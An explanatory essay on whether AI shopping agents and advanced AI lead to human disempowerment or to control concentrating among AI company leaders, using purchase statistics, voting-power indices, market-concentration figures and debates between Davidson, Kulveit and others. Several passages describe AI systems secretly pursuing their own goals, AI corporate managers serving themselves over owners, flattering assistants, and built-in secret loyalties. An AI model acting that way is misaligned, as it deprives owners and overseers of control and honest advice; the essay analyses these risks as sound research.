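# Telling human disempowerment apart from concentration of control among AI companies

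## How AI agents spend money, and what it means to control what they buy

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for someone. In 2026 several technology companies offered consumers agents that shop. A person describes what they want, and the agent searches, compares products, fills in the order form and, if the person lets it, pays. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, works this way, and OpenAI and xAI also have shopping agents. So a growing amount of money goes to products and sellers that an agent picked.

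Observers disagree about who will end up deciding. Some expect human disempowerment, in which no person or group can meaningfully command resources or change large-scale outcomes. Others expect concentration of control, in which only a few people still decide, chiefly those who run the companies behind the agents. A third group thinks users will keep the power to choose, or gain more of it. Disempowerment and concentration can look the same to an ordinary shopper, because in both cases the shopper's requests don't affect what arrives.

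### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks, and she asks her agent to buy a quiet one for under $700 that will arrive by Friday. She hasn't specified exactly how quiet it must be, or its brand, seller, capacity, energy use or warranty, so something else has to determine these. She can also choose whether the agent must ask her before it pays, or leave that at the default setting.

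The agent's underlying language model fills some of the gaps. The developer's training shapes which brands the model tends to mention, what noise level it treats as quiet, and how it weighs a customer's review against a manufacturer's claim. The developer need not have intended any of this, since a preference for one brand can come from the training text without anyone noticing.

Around the model sits the assistant, and its maker has more direct levers. The maker writes the standing instructions, chooses which shops the agent searches, decides how it ranks what it finds and whether advertisers can pay for a place, and sets the default on approval. One company may do both jobs, as OpenAI does, while smaller firms build assistants on models they rent. How the maker earns its money matters too. Muse is free to use, and Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported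 that Meta is relying on fees from the purchases its agents complete to offset the cost of running them. A fee per checkout gives Meta a reason to want the woman to buy today and not think it over for a week. If the fee were higher at some shops than at others, Meta would also have a reason to send her there. Acting on such a reason would be steering: a provider's deliberate influence on what agents choose, through ranking, defaults, advertising, access or training. (A provider is any company that supplies the model, the agent, its default settings or the platform through which it buys.)

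Next, the agent needs access to a retailer. Some online retailers admit shopping agents and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's public-radio report *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026). If the machine that suits the woman best is sold only at Amazon, an agent that Amazon blocks will buy her a different one, and she may never learn why. Walmart took a middle course by letting customers find Black Friday deals through Muse, but by way of its own "Agent Gateway", according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). A retailer that runs such a gateway can decide what an agent sees, in addition to already controlling prices, stock and the order of its listings.

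The next step is checkout, which an agent can complete in two ways. It can use a commerce protocol, a shared set of technical rules under which a store hands its checkout to the agent. OpenAI and Google have each published one. An agent that relies on a protocol can buy only from stores that support it, so the company that publishes the protocol and the stores that adopt it together determine where the agent can shop. Alternatively, the agent can use the store's ordinary web pages, adding goods to the cart and filling in forms as a person would. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that agents placed 15% of their orders through store pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November 23. Muse, which uses store pages, launched between those dates and by the later week was placing about half of the agent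 orders on Forter's network. Over those eleven weeks, the companies that publish protocols lost most of their control over checkout, and stores' rules about automated visitors became much more important.

Payment is the last step. A digital wallet such as Stripe's Link connects the assistant to the woman's bank account, a fraud screener such as Forter checks whether the order looks genuine, and Visa has a protocol that lets an agent prove its identity. These firms can stop a purchase, cap it or demand confirmation, but they have little control over which washing machine the agent chooses. If the woman left approval switched on, she gets another say at this point. She sees a machine, a price and a button, and she can refuse, but she does not see the forty machines that the agent discarded or the shops that turned it away.

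### How much agents buy

The 2026 holiday season was the first for Muse. Published figures for AI's part in it range from about 20% of online sales to less than 0.02% of orders, because the companies that published them counted different things. Forter usefully distinguishes three categories. A referral is a shopper who clicks through to a store from an AI assistant. An AI-influenced sale is any purchase in which AI played some part. An agentic order is one the agent itself placed.

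AI services are referring a fast-growing number of shoppers to retailers, but a person still does the buying. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI chat services and browsers rose 91% in a year. Those visitors were 72% more likely than others to buy something, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in about twice as much revenue per visit. The growth rate does not show how much of the day's $15.6 billion came from these visits, and the higher conversion may be partly because people turn to an assistant when they already intend to buy.

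The largest figure is for sales that AI influenced, though "influence" is a loose term. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of Cyber Week sales worldwide, or 21% of $357 billion, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) later reported that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reported that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy.

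Agents themselves placed only a small share of orders. Manic puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, reports that agents placed $20 million in orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days of 2025. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the highest precise figure, 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those two shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. If agents place larger orders than people do, their share of the value should exceed their share of the transactions. The figures probably come from different groups of merchants. All of these estimates are below the upper limit of 1% of transactions given in International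 Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

AI agents spend little money in total. Adobe's daily totals for online spending in the United States from Black Friday through Cyber Monday add up to $41.5 billion. If agents accounted for between 0.05% and 0.2% of that, they spent roughly $20 million to $80 million.

None of these headline counts separates orders that a person approved from orders that no one did. Unapproved purchases are a subset of agent-placed orders, so their share of all orders can be no higher than the agent-placed share, which is about four in a thousand by the highest of the precise figures and fewer than two in ten thousand by the lowest. Survey answers are also consistent with a low share. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23%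 trusted it to handle transactions for them.

The growth figures are very large and deserve some suspicion. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the 2026 holiday week as in the 2025 season. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agent spending on Stripe was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before, and that a third of the shoppers who used an agent that day were doing so for the first time. Spending would have risen on Black Friday anyway. Huxiu adds that a tiny base, new products and better detection of agents all inflate such growth rates.

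The spending that matters for control is agent-directed spending, in which an agent picks the product, seller or terms, whether or not a person approves the payment. Nobody publishes a figure for it. It is larger than the total agents pay directly, because many people let an assistant choose and then pay themselves. It is smaller than the AI-influenced total, which includes purchases by people who glanced at a recommendation and bought something else. Those two totals put it between well under 1% and about 20% of online sales. Huxiu has a good explanation for why the range is so wide. Online shops made paying easy years ago, but research still takes shoppers' time, so AI may take over deciding what to buy while people keep paying by hand. If so, figures for agent payments will understate how much of the choosing has shifted to AI.

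### What control is

The user, the model's developer, the assistant's maker, the shop, the protocol's designers and the payment firms all shape which washing machine arrives, but it would be odd to say that they all control it. Someone controls an outcome if they can change it in the direction they intend by changing their decision. We can test this by imagining a different decision. If the woman had asked for a top-loading machine, would one have arrived? If Meta's managers had preferred another brand, would she have received it?

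Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar idea in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, starting from the complaint that writers on losing control of AI seldom say what control is. They propose that it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and then to achieve them reliably. Both conditions are necessary. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner does not control the lottery, because she cannot win it reliably. By the first condition, a shopper who asks for exactly the machine that the agent was going to buy anyway has no control over that choice, even though she gets what she wanted.

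They also distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach the goal. An entity may be a person, a company, a loose community, or an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. In the washing machine example, the woman is an entity and the agent is her system for getting clean clothes. If the agent is Muse, Meta is an entity too, and the same agent is part of its system for earning fees. As long as both goals lead to the same machine, we can't tell whose system the agent is, so evidence about control has to come from cases where the two goals favour different purchases.

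On this account, an entity must meet four requirements to be in control. It must be able to set and reset goals, and it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, which Chin and colleagues, borrowing from cybernetics, call requisite variety. The goals of the system's parts must also line up well enough with the goal of the whole. The woman could fail on any of these. Her sensing is poor because she sees only the machine on the approval screen. If sellers flood the shops with thousands of sponsored listings, her agent may lack the capacity to sort through them. The agent's maker may have tuned it for quick checkouts, so its goals may not match hers.

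Ownership, nominal control and benefit are often mistaken for effective control. Someone has effective control if a different decision by them would have produced a different outcome. Nominal control is the title or legal right to decide. The woman owns the bank account and will own the machine, and a shareholder owns part of Meta, but either may lack effective control. The manufacturer of the chosen machine benefits from the sale even if it did nothing to bring it about, and the woman may be delighted with a purchase in which she had no say.

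Influence is harder to distinguish from control, and the difference matters more. A stranger who praised a brand on a forum years ago may have slightly affected a model's training, and so what an agent buys, without knowing it or being able to direct the effect. Similarly, if a model favours a brand because of an accident in its training data, the developer has influenced a great many purchases without its managers controlling any of them. If researchers found that one company's agents bought one brand of washing machine far more often than shoppers used to, the finding would fit deliberate steering and an accident unknown to the company's staff equally well.

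Some theorists doubt that anyone controls social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a complex system such as politics, not command it. A market seems to be a similar system. In place of control, Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how the system behaves, shaping its conditions, and adjusting. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very nearly what control amounts to when an entity works through constraints and incentives. That seems right for agents that shop. A company that sets a default for millions of agents can shift their overall purchases in a direction it chose without ordering any particular purchase.

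Control also depends on who has it and at what level. The woman may not care about the brand and may be glad to let the agent choose it, while she still decides how much to spend and whether to use an agent at all. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Delegation alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost control overall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole societies, arguing that people who hand over a great deal may still have effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

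### A committee of three

We can tell the possible outcomes apart with a small example. Ann, Ben and Carla sit on an apartment building's committee and vote yes or no to tell a purchasing agent whether to replace the shared washing machine. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each member's control as the share of the others' possible vote combinations in which that member's vote decides the result.

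Suppose the agent follows the majority. Ben and Carla can both vote yes, both vote no, or split in either direction. Ann's vote decides the outcome only when they split, which is two of the four cases, so her index is 1/2. By symmetry, so is everyone else's. If the agent does whatever Ann says, she alone decides in every case, so the indices for Ann, Ben and Carla are (1, 0, 0). If the agent ignores the votes, all three indices are 0.

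Those three cases illustrate the three outcomes. The users keep control under majority rule, control is concentrated when Ann is dictator, and the committee has no control when the agent ignores the votes.

Most of the people who might gain control over what agents buy are not on the committee, so we also need to consider a fourth person, the head of the company that provides the agent.

| What the agent does | Ann | Ben | Carla | Head of the provider |
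|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the committee's majority | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Follows Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the head of the provider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The committee's scores are the same in the bottom two rows. However long Ann, Ben and Carla tested the agent, they could find that their votes never matter and still not know whether someone else is deciding or no one is. Only the last column distinguishes concentration of control from disempowerment, and users cannot observe what it measures.

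A dictator redistributes control, while an agent that ignores everyone destroys it. The scores do not have a fixed total, since they sum to 3/2 under majority rule and to 1 under a dictator. But under a dictator, one person can still change the purchase. If Ann decides, changing her mind changes what is bought, so Ben and Carla can argue with her, bargain with her or vote her off the committee. If every score is zero, no person or group can change the purchase by voting. To see why, suppose two vote patterns led to different purchases. We could get from one pattern to the other by changing one vote at a time. At some step the purchase would have to change, and whoever changed their vote at that step would have a score above zero, which contradicts the assumption that every score is zero.

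The agent did not necessarily gain the control that the people lost. The scores would be zero whether it pursued a goal of its own, followed some accident of its training, or picked at random. Chin and colleagues make this point more generally: humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

However, very low scores are normal in large groups. In a majority vote among a million and one people, each person has an index of about 0.0008, meaning that one person's vote decides the outcome in roughly one of every 1,250 voting patterns. Most people in a large market have always been in that position. A shopper who feels that her choices make no difference to what the appliance industry produces is nearly right, but it does not follow that shoppers together have lost control of it.

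Some authors rescale the index so that the scores add up to one. The scores under majority rule become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and those in the dictator's case stay the same. When the agent ignores everyone, the rescaled scores are undefined, because calculating them means dividing zero by zero. Like the rescaled index, market shares and other measures of concentration show how people or firms divide a whole, so they apply only when somebody holds it.

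Real agents will mix the cases in these rows. Suppose an agent follows the majority 60% of the time, Ann 30% of the time and nobody 10% of the time. Ann then scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.3 each. Power has shifted towards Ann, and the total has fallen slightly, so concentration and disempowerment can happen at the same time.

The index also leaves out who chooses the proposal. If the agent proposes one washing machine and the committee votes yes or no, each member scores 1/2 on that proposal but has no control over which machine the agent proposed. The woman at her approval screen is in the same situation. Her veto gives her effective control over whether she buys this machine today, but she may have little more than nominal control over the choice among all the machines on sale.

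A row of zeros also need not be permanent. Ann, Ben and Carla may be unable to change what the agent buys but still be able to get rid of the agent. In that case they have lost control of the purchase but still control whether to keep the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. They say people might live comfortably in that state.

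### If everyone agreed

In an online forum debate about disempowerment, one participant proposed a test of unanimity: if all humans agreed on some action, would it happen? The committee, with the head of the provider included, passes this test whether the majority, Ann or the head of the provider decides, because whoever decides is among those who agree. It fails when the agent ignores everyone, unless the agent was going to do what they agreed on anyway. The test therefore has to cover agreement on either answer. If the committee unanimously wants a new machine and gets one, it has learned little until it has also unanimously wanted to keep the old one and been able to.

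The participant who offered the test added that weaker versions of it already fail. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not reliably make that happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. Even a supermajority could not do it quickly. A critic could then say that AI has changed nothing, because people never had this control.

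Another participant replied that supermajorities can do such things fairly reliably by passing laws when they care enough. When a supermajority fails, it may be because it excludes the powerful, which would show that power is uneven among people, not that people as a whole are disempowered. In the committee example, when Ann decides alone, Ben and Carla are a two-thirds majority and lose every time they disagree with her, yet all three together would get their way. A majority's failure is therefore what we would expect if control had concentrated, and it doesn't by itself show that people as a whole have lost control. The first participant was still worried. Power that is already uneven can pass from the few people who hold it to AI systems, and in the meantime most people have lost control under either description.

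The unanimity test separates disempowerment from everything else, but it doesn't distinguish a world in which users decide from one in which a single executive does, since both pass. It's also impossible to run on all of humanity. The nearest practical substitute is to look for cases in which the people who supposedly decide, including the provider's leaders, all want the same change and the agents keep buying as before.

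The unanimity test also takes agreement for granted, and reaching agreement is often the hard part. Chin and colleagues count a group's inability to come together and choose goals as one way it loses control. A billion shoppers might all dislike how their agents choose washing machines, each without knowing that the others do. They would pass the test even though their agents kept choosing the same way.

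## The view that control moves to the few people who run AI companies

If a handful of executives decided what agents buy, humanity would still pass the unanimity test, because those executives are people. Some researchers expect AI to lead to roughly that outcome. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit's group argues that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system setting out to take it. Davidson thinks the forces they describe would shift power from most people to a few.

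Davidson argues that people will receive the income when AI does the work, because they own the capital, including the AI systems. But only some people own much capital. Those owners, along with the heads of governments and AI companies, can ask AI for honest advice about where events are heading, and are few enough to strike deals with one another. The part of the argument about shopping comes from competition authorities and economists rather than Davidson. They argue that the companies that provide agents stand between buyers and sellers and can steer what people buy.

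### Who owns the capital

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence once AI does their jobs, because they will no longer earn wages. Davidson agrees that people will lose their wages but not that humans as a group will lose influence. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy produces $100 of income, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. If AI replaces every worker and is paid nothing, the owners receive the whole $100. Humans still receive all the income, but workers without savings receive none of it, so the same argument implies that income will be concentrated among fewer people.

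Davidson has two responses to the concern that AI systems might earn their own wages. First, companies can make more copies of an AI as fast as they can build computers, so competition among the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, much as Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep wages at subsistence level. Second, if AI pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also doesn't see why competition would favour businesses that AI systems own, because a human owner can let AI run a company without supervision, match the efficiency of an AI-owned rival, and keep the profits.

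All this assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it works for want. If the AI that invests a family's savings secretly pursues a different goal, owning those savings will not help the family much. Davidson accepts this, and says he disagrees with Kulveit about what happens when alignment succeeds. Kulveit's side replies that even then, an institution can collect income in someone's name without giving that person any say in how to use it.

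### Corporations run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal entity that would let AI systems manage property directly. Governments would create this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, mainly so that courts can tell who is responsible when one of millions of AI agents causes harm. AI systems would run the A-corp, which could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act would count as the corporation's only if it carried the certificate.

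Davidson's premise passes this test on paper, because the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, who could take its assets out as dividends and wind it up. It is less clear that those owners would have effective control. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard the corporation's money and computing power carefully, because they need both to achieve their own goals. Managers would share authority only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their assets and fail. The A-corps that survived would each pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of their senior AI managers. Nothing in this process would bring those managers' goals into line with the owners'.

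The authors acknowledge part of this difficulty in a footnote. They say an owner would not normally want an AI to spend the corporation's assets on private aims, but the owner of a successful A-corp might agree to it as a kind of salary. An owner who watches closely and can live without the business could hold such salaries down. An owner who depends on the income and doesn't understand how the managers earn it is in a weaker position. Limited liability, which the authors favour, would also give owners less reason to watch, since they would usually risk only what they had invested.

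Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of a company that consists only of AI, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would disempower people by arguing that the gains from automation may otherwise go to the few companies that develop AI, whereas governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose A-corps partly as a remedy for concentration, and accept some risk that AI systems will come to control a large part of the economy. A-corps remain a proposal, though Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software.

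### Standing between buyer and seller

Owning capital does not by itself let anyone decide what other people buy, so the view relies on the providers' position to explain that power. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined that position in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, after a public consultation that drew about 40 responses.

The regulator contrasts search engines, which show a page of links, with agents, which can answer a request with a single response that mentions only a few products. A seller missing from that response probably loses the sale, so sellers depend more on appearing in agents' answers as more shoppers begin with an agent. When the purchase happens inside the agent, sellers also stop receiving data on how their customers behave, which makes it harder for them to improve their service. The provider sets the criteria for appearing, so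 it can favour its own services, partners or advertisers. According to *AI agents*, the regulator's press release, agents currently send online stores less than 5% of their traffic, but the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

Providers have more of this power in shopping than in some other services. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, the regulator's full French text, quotes a respondent who pointed out that a user who wants a chatbot to work with an outside app must normally name the app. But when the user asks for a product, the model picks the merchant and the offer to display.

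Competition might stop a provider from abusing its position, since a user who gets bad recommendations can try another agent. The regulator thinks launching an agent is fairly easy, because a start-up can rent a model, but reaching enough users is hard. Microsoft has built Copilot into Office, Google has built Gemini into Android, and Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp. An agent that has stored years of a user's history is also hard to leave. The European Commission has ordered interim measures to restore free access to WhatsApp for assistants that compete with Meta's. But the regulator acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three largest providers without owning a phone system or a messaging service.

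The few people who gain control might work at companies that control phones and messaging apps rather than at AI developers. Bostoen and Krämer's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a study of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, distinguishes two dangers. The owner of an operating system could shut out rival agents, or a powerful agent could itself become a gatekeeper and steer demand.

Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, define this kind of control more exactly. Information power comes from selecting and ordering the options that users see. Intermediation power comes from standing between two groups, especially when businesses need the intermediary to reach customers. A platform has recommendation power when it has both, so that it can steer users' choices and sellers cannot easily bypass it. A product-review site may have only information power, since sellers can reach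 buyers in other ways. A payment network that many stores depend on has intermediation power but does not rank products. An agent that picks products for millions of people, and that sellers cannot ignore, would have both.

A platform may use its recommendation power for many purposes. Franck and Peitz compare independent advice with fifteen other objectives that could shape recommendations. A platform might want commissions from sellers, sales of its own products, payments for placement, or data about users' preferences. It might also want to keep users from leaving, promote public welfare, or protect users from dangerous products. The same ranking can serve several of these objectives, and users and sellers usually can't see which one explains it. If Meta's agent recommended an expensive washing machine, the reason could be a fee, a safety record, or a guess about the buyer's taste. Sally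 Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should make sure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a company.

The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, returned to the subject in November 2026 with a report called *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*. Colville (2026), who co-wrote the report, summarises it in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. He writes that companies hope a single assistant will handle people's shopping, travel, news and messages, and that a company with a dominant assistant could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour whoever pays, and use personal data to set each customer's price. He counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that those companies can build their assistants around. He agrees, however, that the risks are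 lower while users can easily change agents, and he reports that six large companies have launched personal agents since the middle of 2026. This many launches in a few months suggests that the market is contested, at least for now. The danger he describes depends on most of these agents failing or on users finding it hard to switch.

The evidence that providers could steer users is stronger than the evidence that they do. The regulator ran a small experiment on product recommendations, but agents could not yet complete purchases in France when it published its opinion. Providers also disagree about advertising, the most obvious motive for steering. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, while Perplexity, a smaller AI search company, dropped its own tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic promised to keep its assistant free of ads.

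### What a market share of 84% means

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to a figure the Autorité de la concurrence took from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of a hundred equal firms.

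The three firms' combined share is enough to calculate a minimum for the index. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is lowest when the firms have equal shares, and three shares of 28% give 3 × 28² = 2,352. Smaller firms can only add to this. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, reports Sensor Tower's estimates of the individual shares as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude. Their squares add up to about 3,026. If no other assistant is larger than Claude, the rest of the market can add at most 134, so the index is between about 3,026 and 3,160.

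The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 describe a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The previous guidelines, from 2010, used 2,500. The minimum of 2,352 is above the newer threshold but below the older one, while the figure from the individual shares is above both. A high score means that few companies serve most users, but it does not mean that anyone has broken the law, since the agencies use these thresholds to judge mergers.

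A share of users is a poor guide to who controls spending. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts the monthly users behind the estimates at 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. Dividing each number by the matching share gives about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to have divided each assistant's users by the sum for all assistants. A person who uses two assistants therefore counts twice, and the French regulator found that people often use several. User share also counts someone who only wants help with homework the same as someone whose agent does all the household shopping.

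The shares also date from before Meta launched Muse. Meta is not among the three companies with 84% of users, but Muse accounted for half of the late-November agent orders on Forter's network, and that share alone would contribute 2,500 to the index. If Forter's network is typical, agent orders are about as concentrated as assistant users, but around a different company.

A share of orders would still not measure control. If one provider's agents made 46% of all agent purchases, but users checked the choices so carefully that its managers could change only 2% of them, those managers would control about 0.9% of the market. The managers of a rival with 10% of purchases and more trusting users might be able to change 30% of those purchases, and so control 3% of the market. The index would be the same whether managers could redirect every purchase or none.

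Market shares can also understate concentration. Perplexity's agent runs on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apple has arranged for Google's Gemini models to power Siri. A bias in one developer's model could therefore affect purchases counted in another company's market share.

### Why the people at the top might keep control

An executive's power to steer shoppers would not last if the executive were about to lose power too. Davidson finds it hard to see how that would happen with aligned AI. In his scenario, the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries would have truthful AI assistants, more intelligent than any human adviser, that would warn them if they were heading for disaster. Since they would not want to lose everything, they would try to agree on a way out.

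He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between rivals. Suppose the heads of two AI companies each choose whether to keep humans in charge of important decisions or to race by handing those decisions to AI. Each gets 3 points if both keep humans in charge and 1 point if both race. If only one races, that one gets 5 points and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point.

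Repetition can change this. Suppose each of them values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Racing now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which is a gain of 5 followed by 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more, so with these payoffs the two can cooperate if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

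Cooperation in the model could break down if one company could win a permanent lead in a single round, because its head would have no reason to fear the other's response. Control would then pass to even fewer people, but humans would still hold it as long as the winner's AI was aligned. Davidson's view is harder to defend if all the companies keep racing, none of them wins, and each hands more and more decisions to AI to keep up.

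Davidson tries to give the strongest version of that story himself. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of executives and officials who would all have to agree. In his scenario, no country lets another inspect its AI systems closely enough to check that they will keep a promise. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering honest AI on awkward subjects. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too, and their leaders no longer have an adviser that will warn them.

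He finds this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. Employees would also have good reason to want honest models for their own use, even if their company sold flattering ones. His reply is plausible for facts that someone can check soon, but weaker for a question such as whether humans will have lost control in twenty years, because no one can grade the answer in time to train on it.

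Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough and wrote them after a couple of days' thought, so the number is best read as his opinion. His estimate implies that concentration is likelier than the disempowerment of all humans only if alignment succeeds. For example, suppose disempowerment with aligned AI has a probability of 1%, while extreme concentration and a misalignment catastrophe have 10% each. If the catastrophe also leaves all humans without control, the total probability that everyone loses control is 11%, slightly more than the probability of concentration.

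### From market power to political power

Companies that dominate shopping agents could charge high commissions for decades while elections, courts and rival industries carried on as before. Concentration on the scale Davidson has in mind requires much more than this. Rose Hadshar describes how it might happen in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She fears that a handful of people will make all the important decisions about the future.

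Today, large projects need many people to cooperate. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI can do these workers' jobs, a small group can act without persuading anybody else. The most direct danger is a seizure of power. A leader might command military AI trained to obey one person, a company might build secret loyalties into systems it sells to a government, or an attacker might hack an army's machines.

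Wealth could produce a similar result more slowly. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Davidson suggests that governments could tax the earnings of AI and share them out, but this relies on governments still wanting to do so. He accepts that most citizens could lose influence in this way, and calls the result gradual power concentration. It can happen without a plot, because owners and executives can let competition run its course while everyone else loses bargaining power.

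In an extreme case, one company might outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would have 99% after about 40 years, or after about 14 years if it doubled in size every year. Hadshar thinks many complications make this unlikely. In this example, one complication is that the company would have to keep its lead over every rival and government for the whole period.

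Her third concern, which she says researchers have studied least, is that people may stop understanding what is happening to them. This is also the concern closest to shopping agents. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, because the companies trained them to or because no one considered how the training might bias them. An assistant that recommends its maker's partners to someone buying a washing machine might also defend its maker's merger to someone asking about politics. Such bias could weaken opposition to the company.

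On this view, the leaders stay in control because AI advises them honestly, while most people lose control partly because they lack such advice. If everyone had an honest adviser, as Davidson hopes, ordinary people could also foresee this and organise against it. If no one did, the leaders could lose control as well. Concentration is therefore most likely if honest, capable AI exists but only a few can use it. Hadshar expects something like this if companies keep their best models for themselves, which they already do with some of them. She also lists developments that would work against concentration. AI progress might slow enough for laggards to catch up, competition might keep giving consumers better models, and today's powerful people, most of whom would lose out to a smaller group, might use their influence to stop it.

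## The view that everyone loses control, including the people who run the companies

Davidson relies on a small group of leaders who can see trouble coming and agree to stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), whom he was answering, expect those leaders to lose control along with everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. Once AI can do the work and the thinking, these systems will no longer need them, and humans could lose their influence permanently.

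Most of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" is about humanity as a whole. The paper notes that other writers worry about AI concentrating power in a small group, and replies that much of that power might pass to AI systems instead, but it says little about how a chief executive or a president would lose control. Kulveit and some of his five co-authors explained that later, mainly in informal online discussions with Davidson and other critics.

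### Two ways people keep an economy working for them

People influence the economy explicitly when they act deliberately, for example by boycotting a company, going on strike or buying goods that match their values. They also influence it implicitly, because businesses need their spending and their work. A café serves coffee that people like because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen an economy without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product and pay for labour is about 60%, so people are both the main customers and the main producers.

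AI could weaken both channels. Workers whom AI replaces lose their wages and so most of their power as customers, and their strikes no longer matter. AI may also start to make decisions that people used to make, from a company's choice of suppliers to a shopper's choice of product. The woman with the broken washing machine could lose influence either way. If she loses her job, she has less to spend. If her agent picks the machine, she has as much to spend as before, but the purchase reflects her preferences less. Shopping agents directly affect only this second kind of loss.

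Governments too depend on their citizens, who pay the taxes that Hadshar discusses and serve as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. Cultural beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another.

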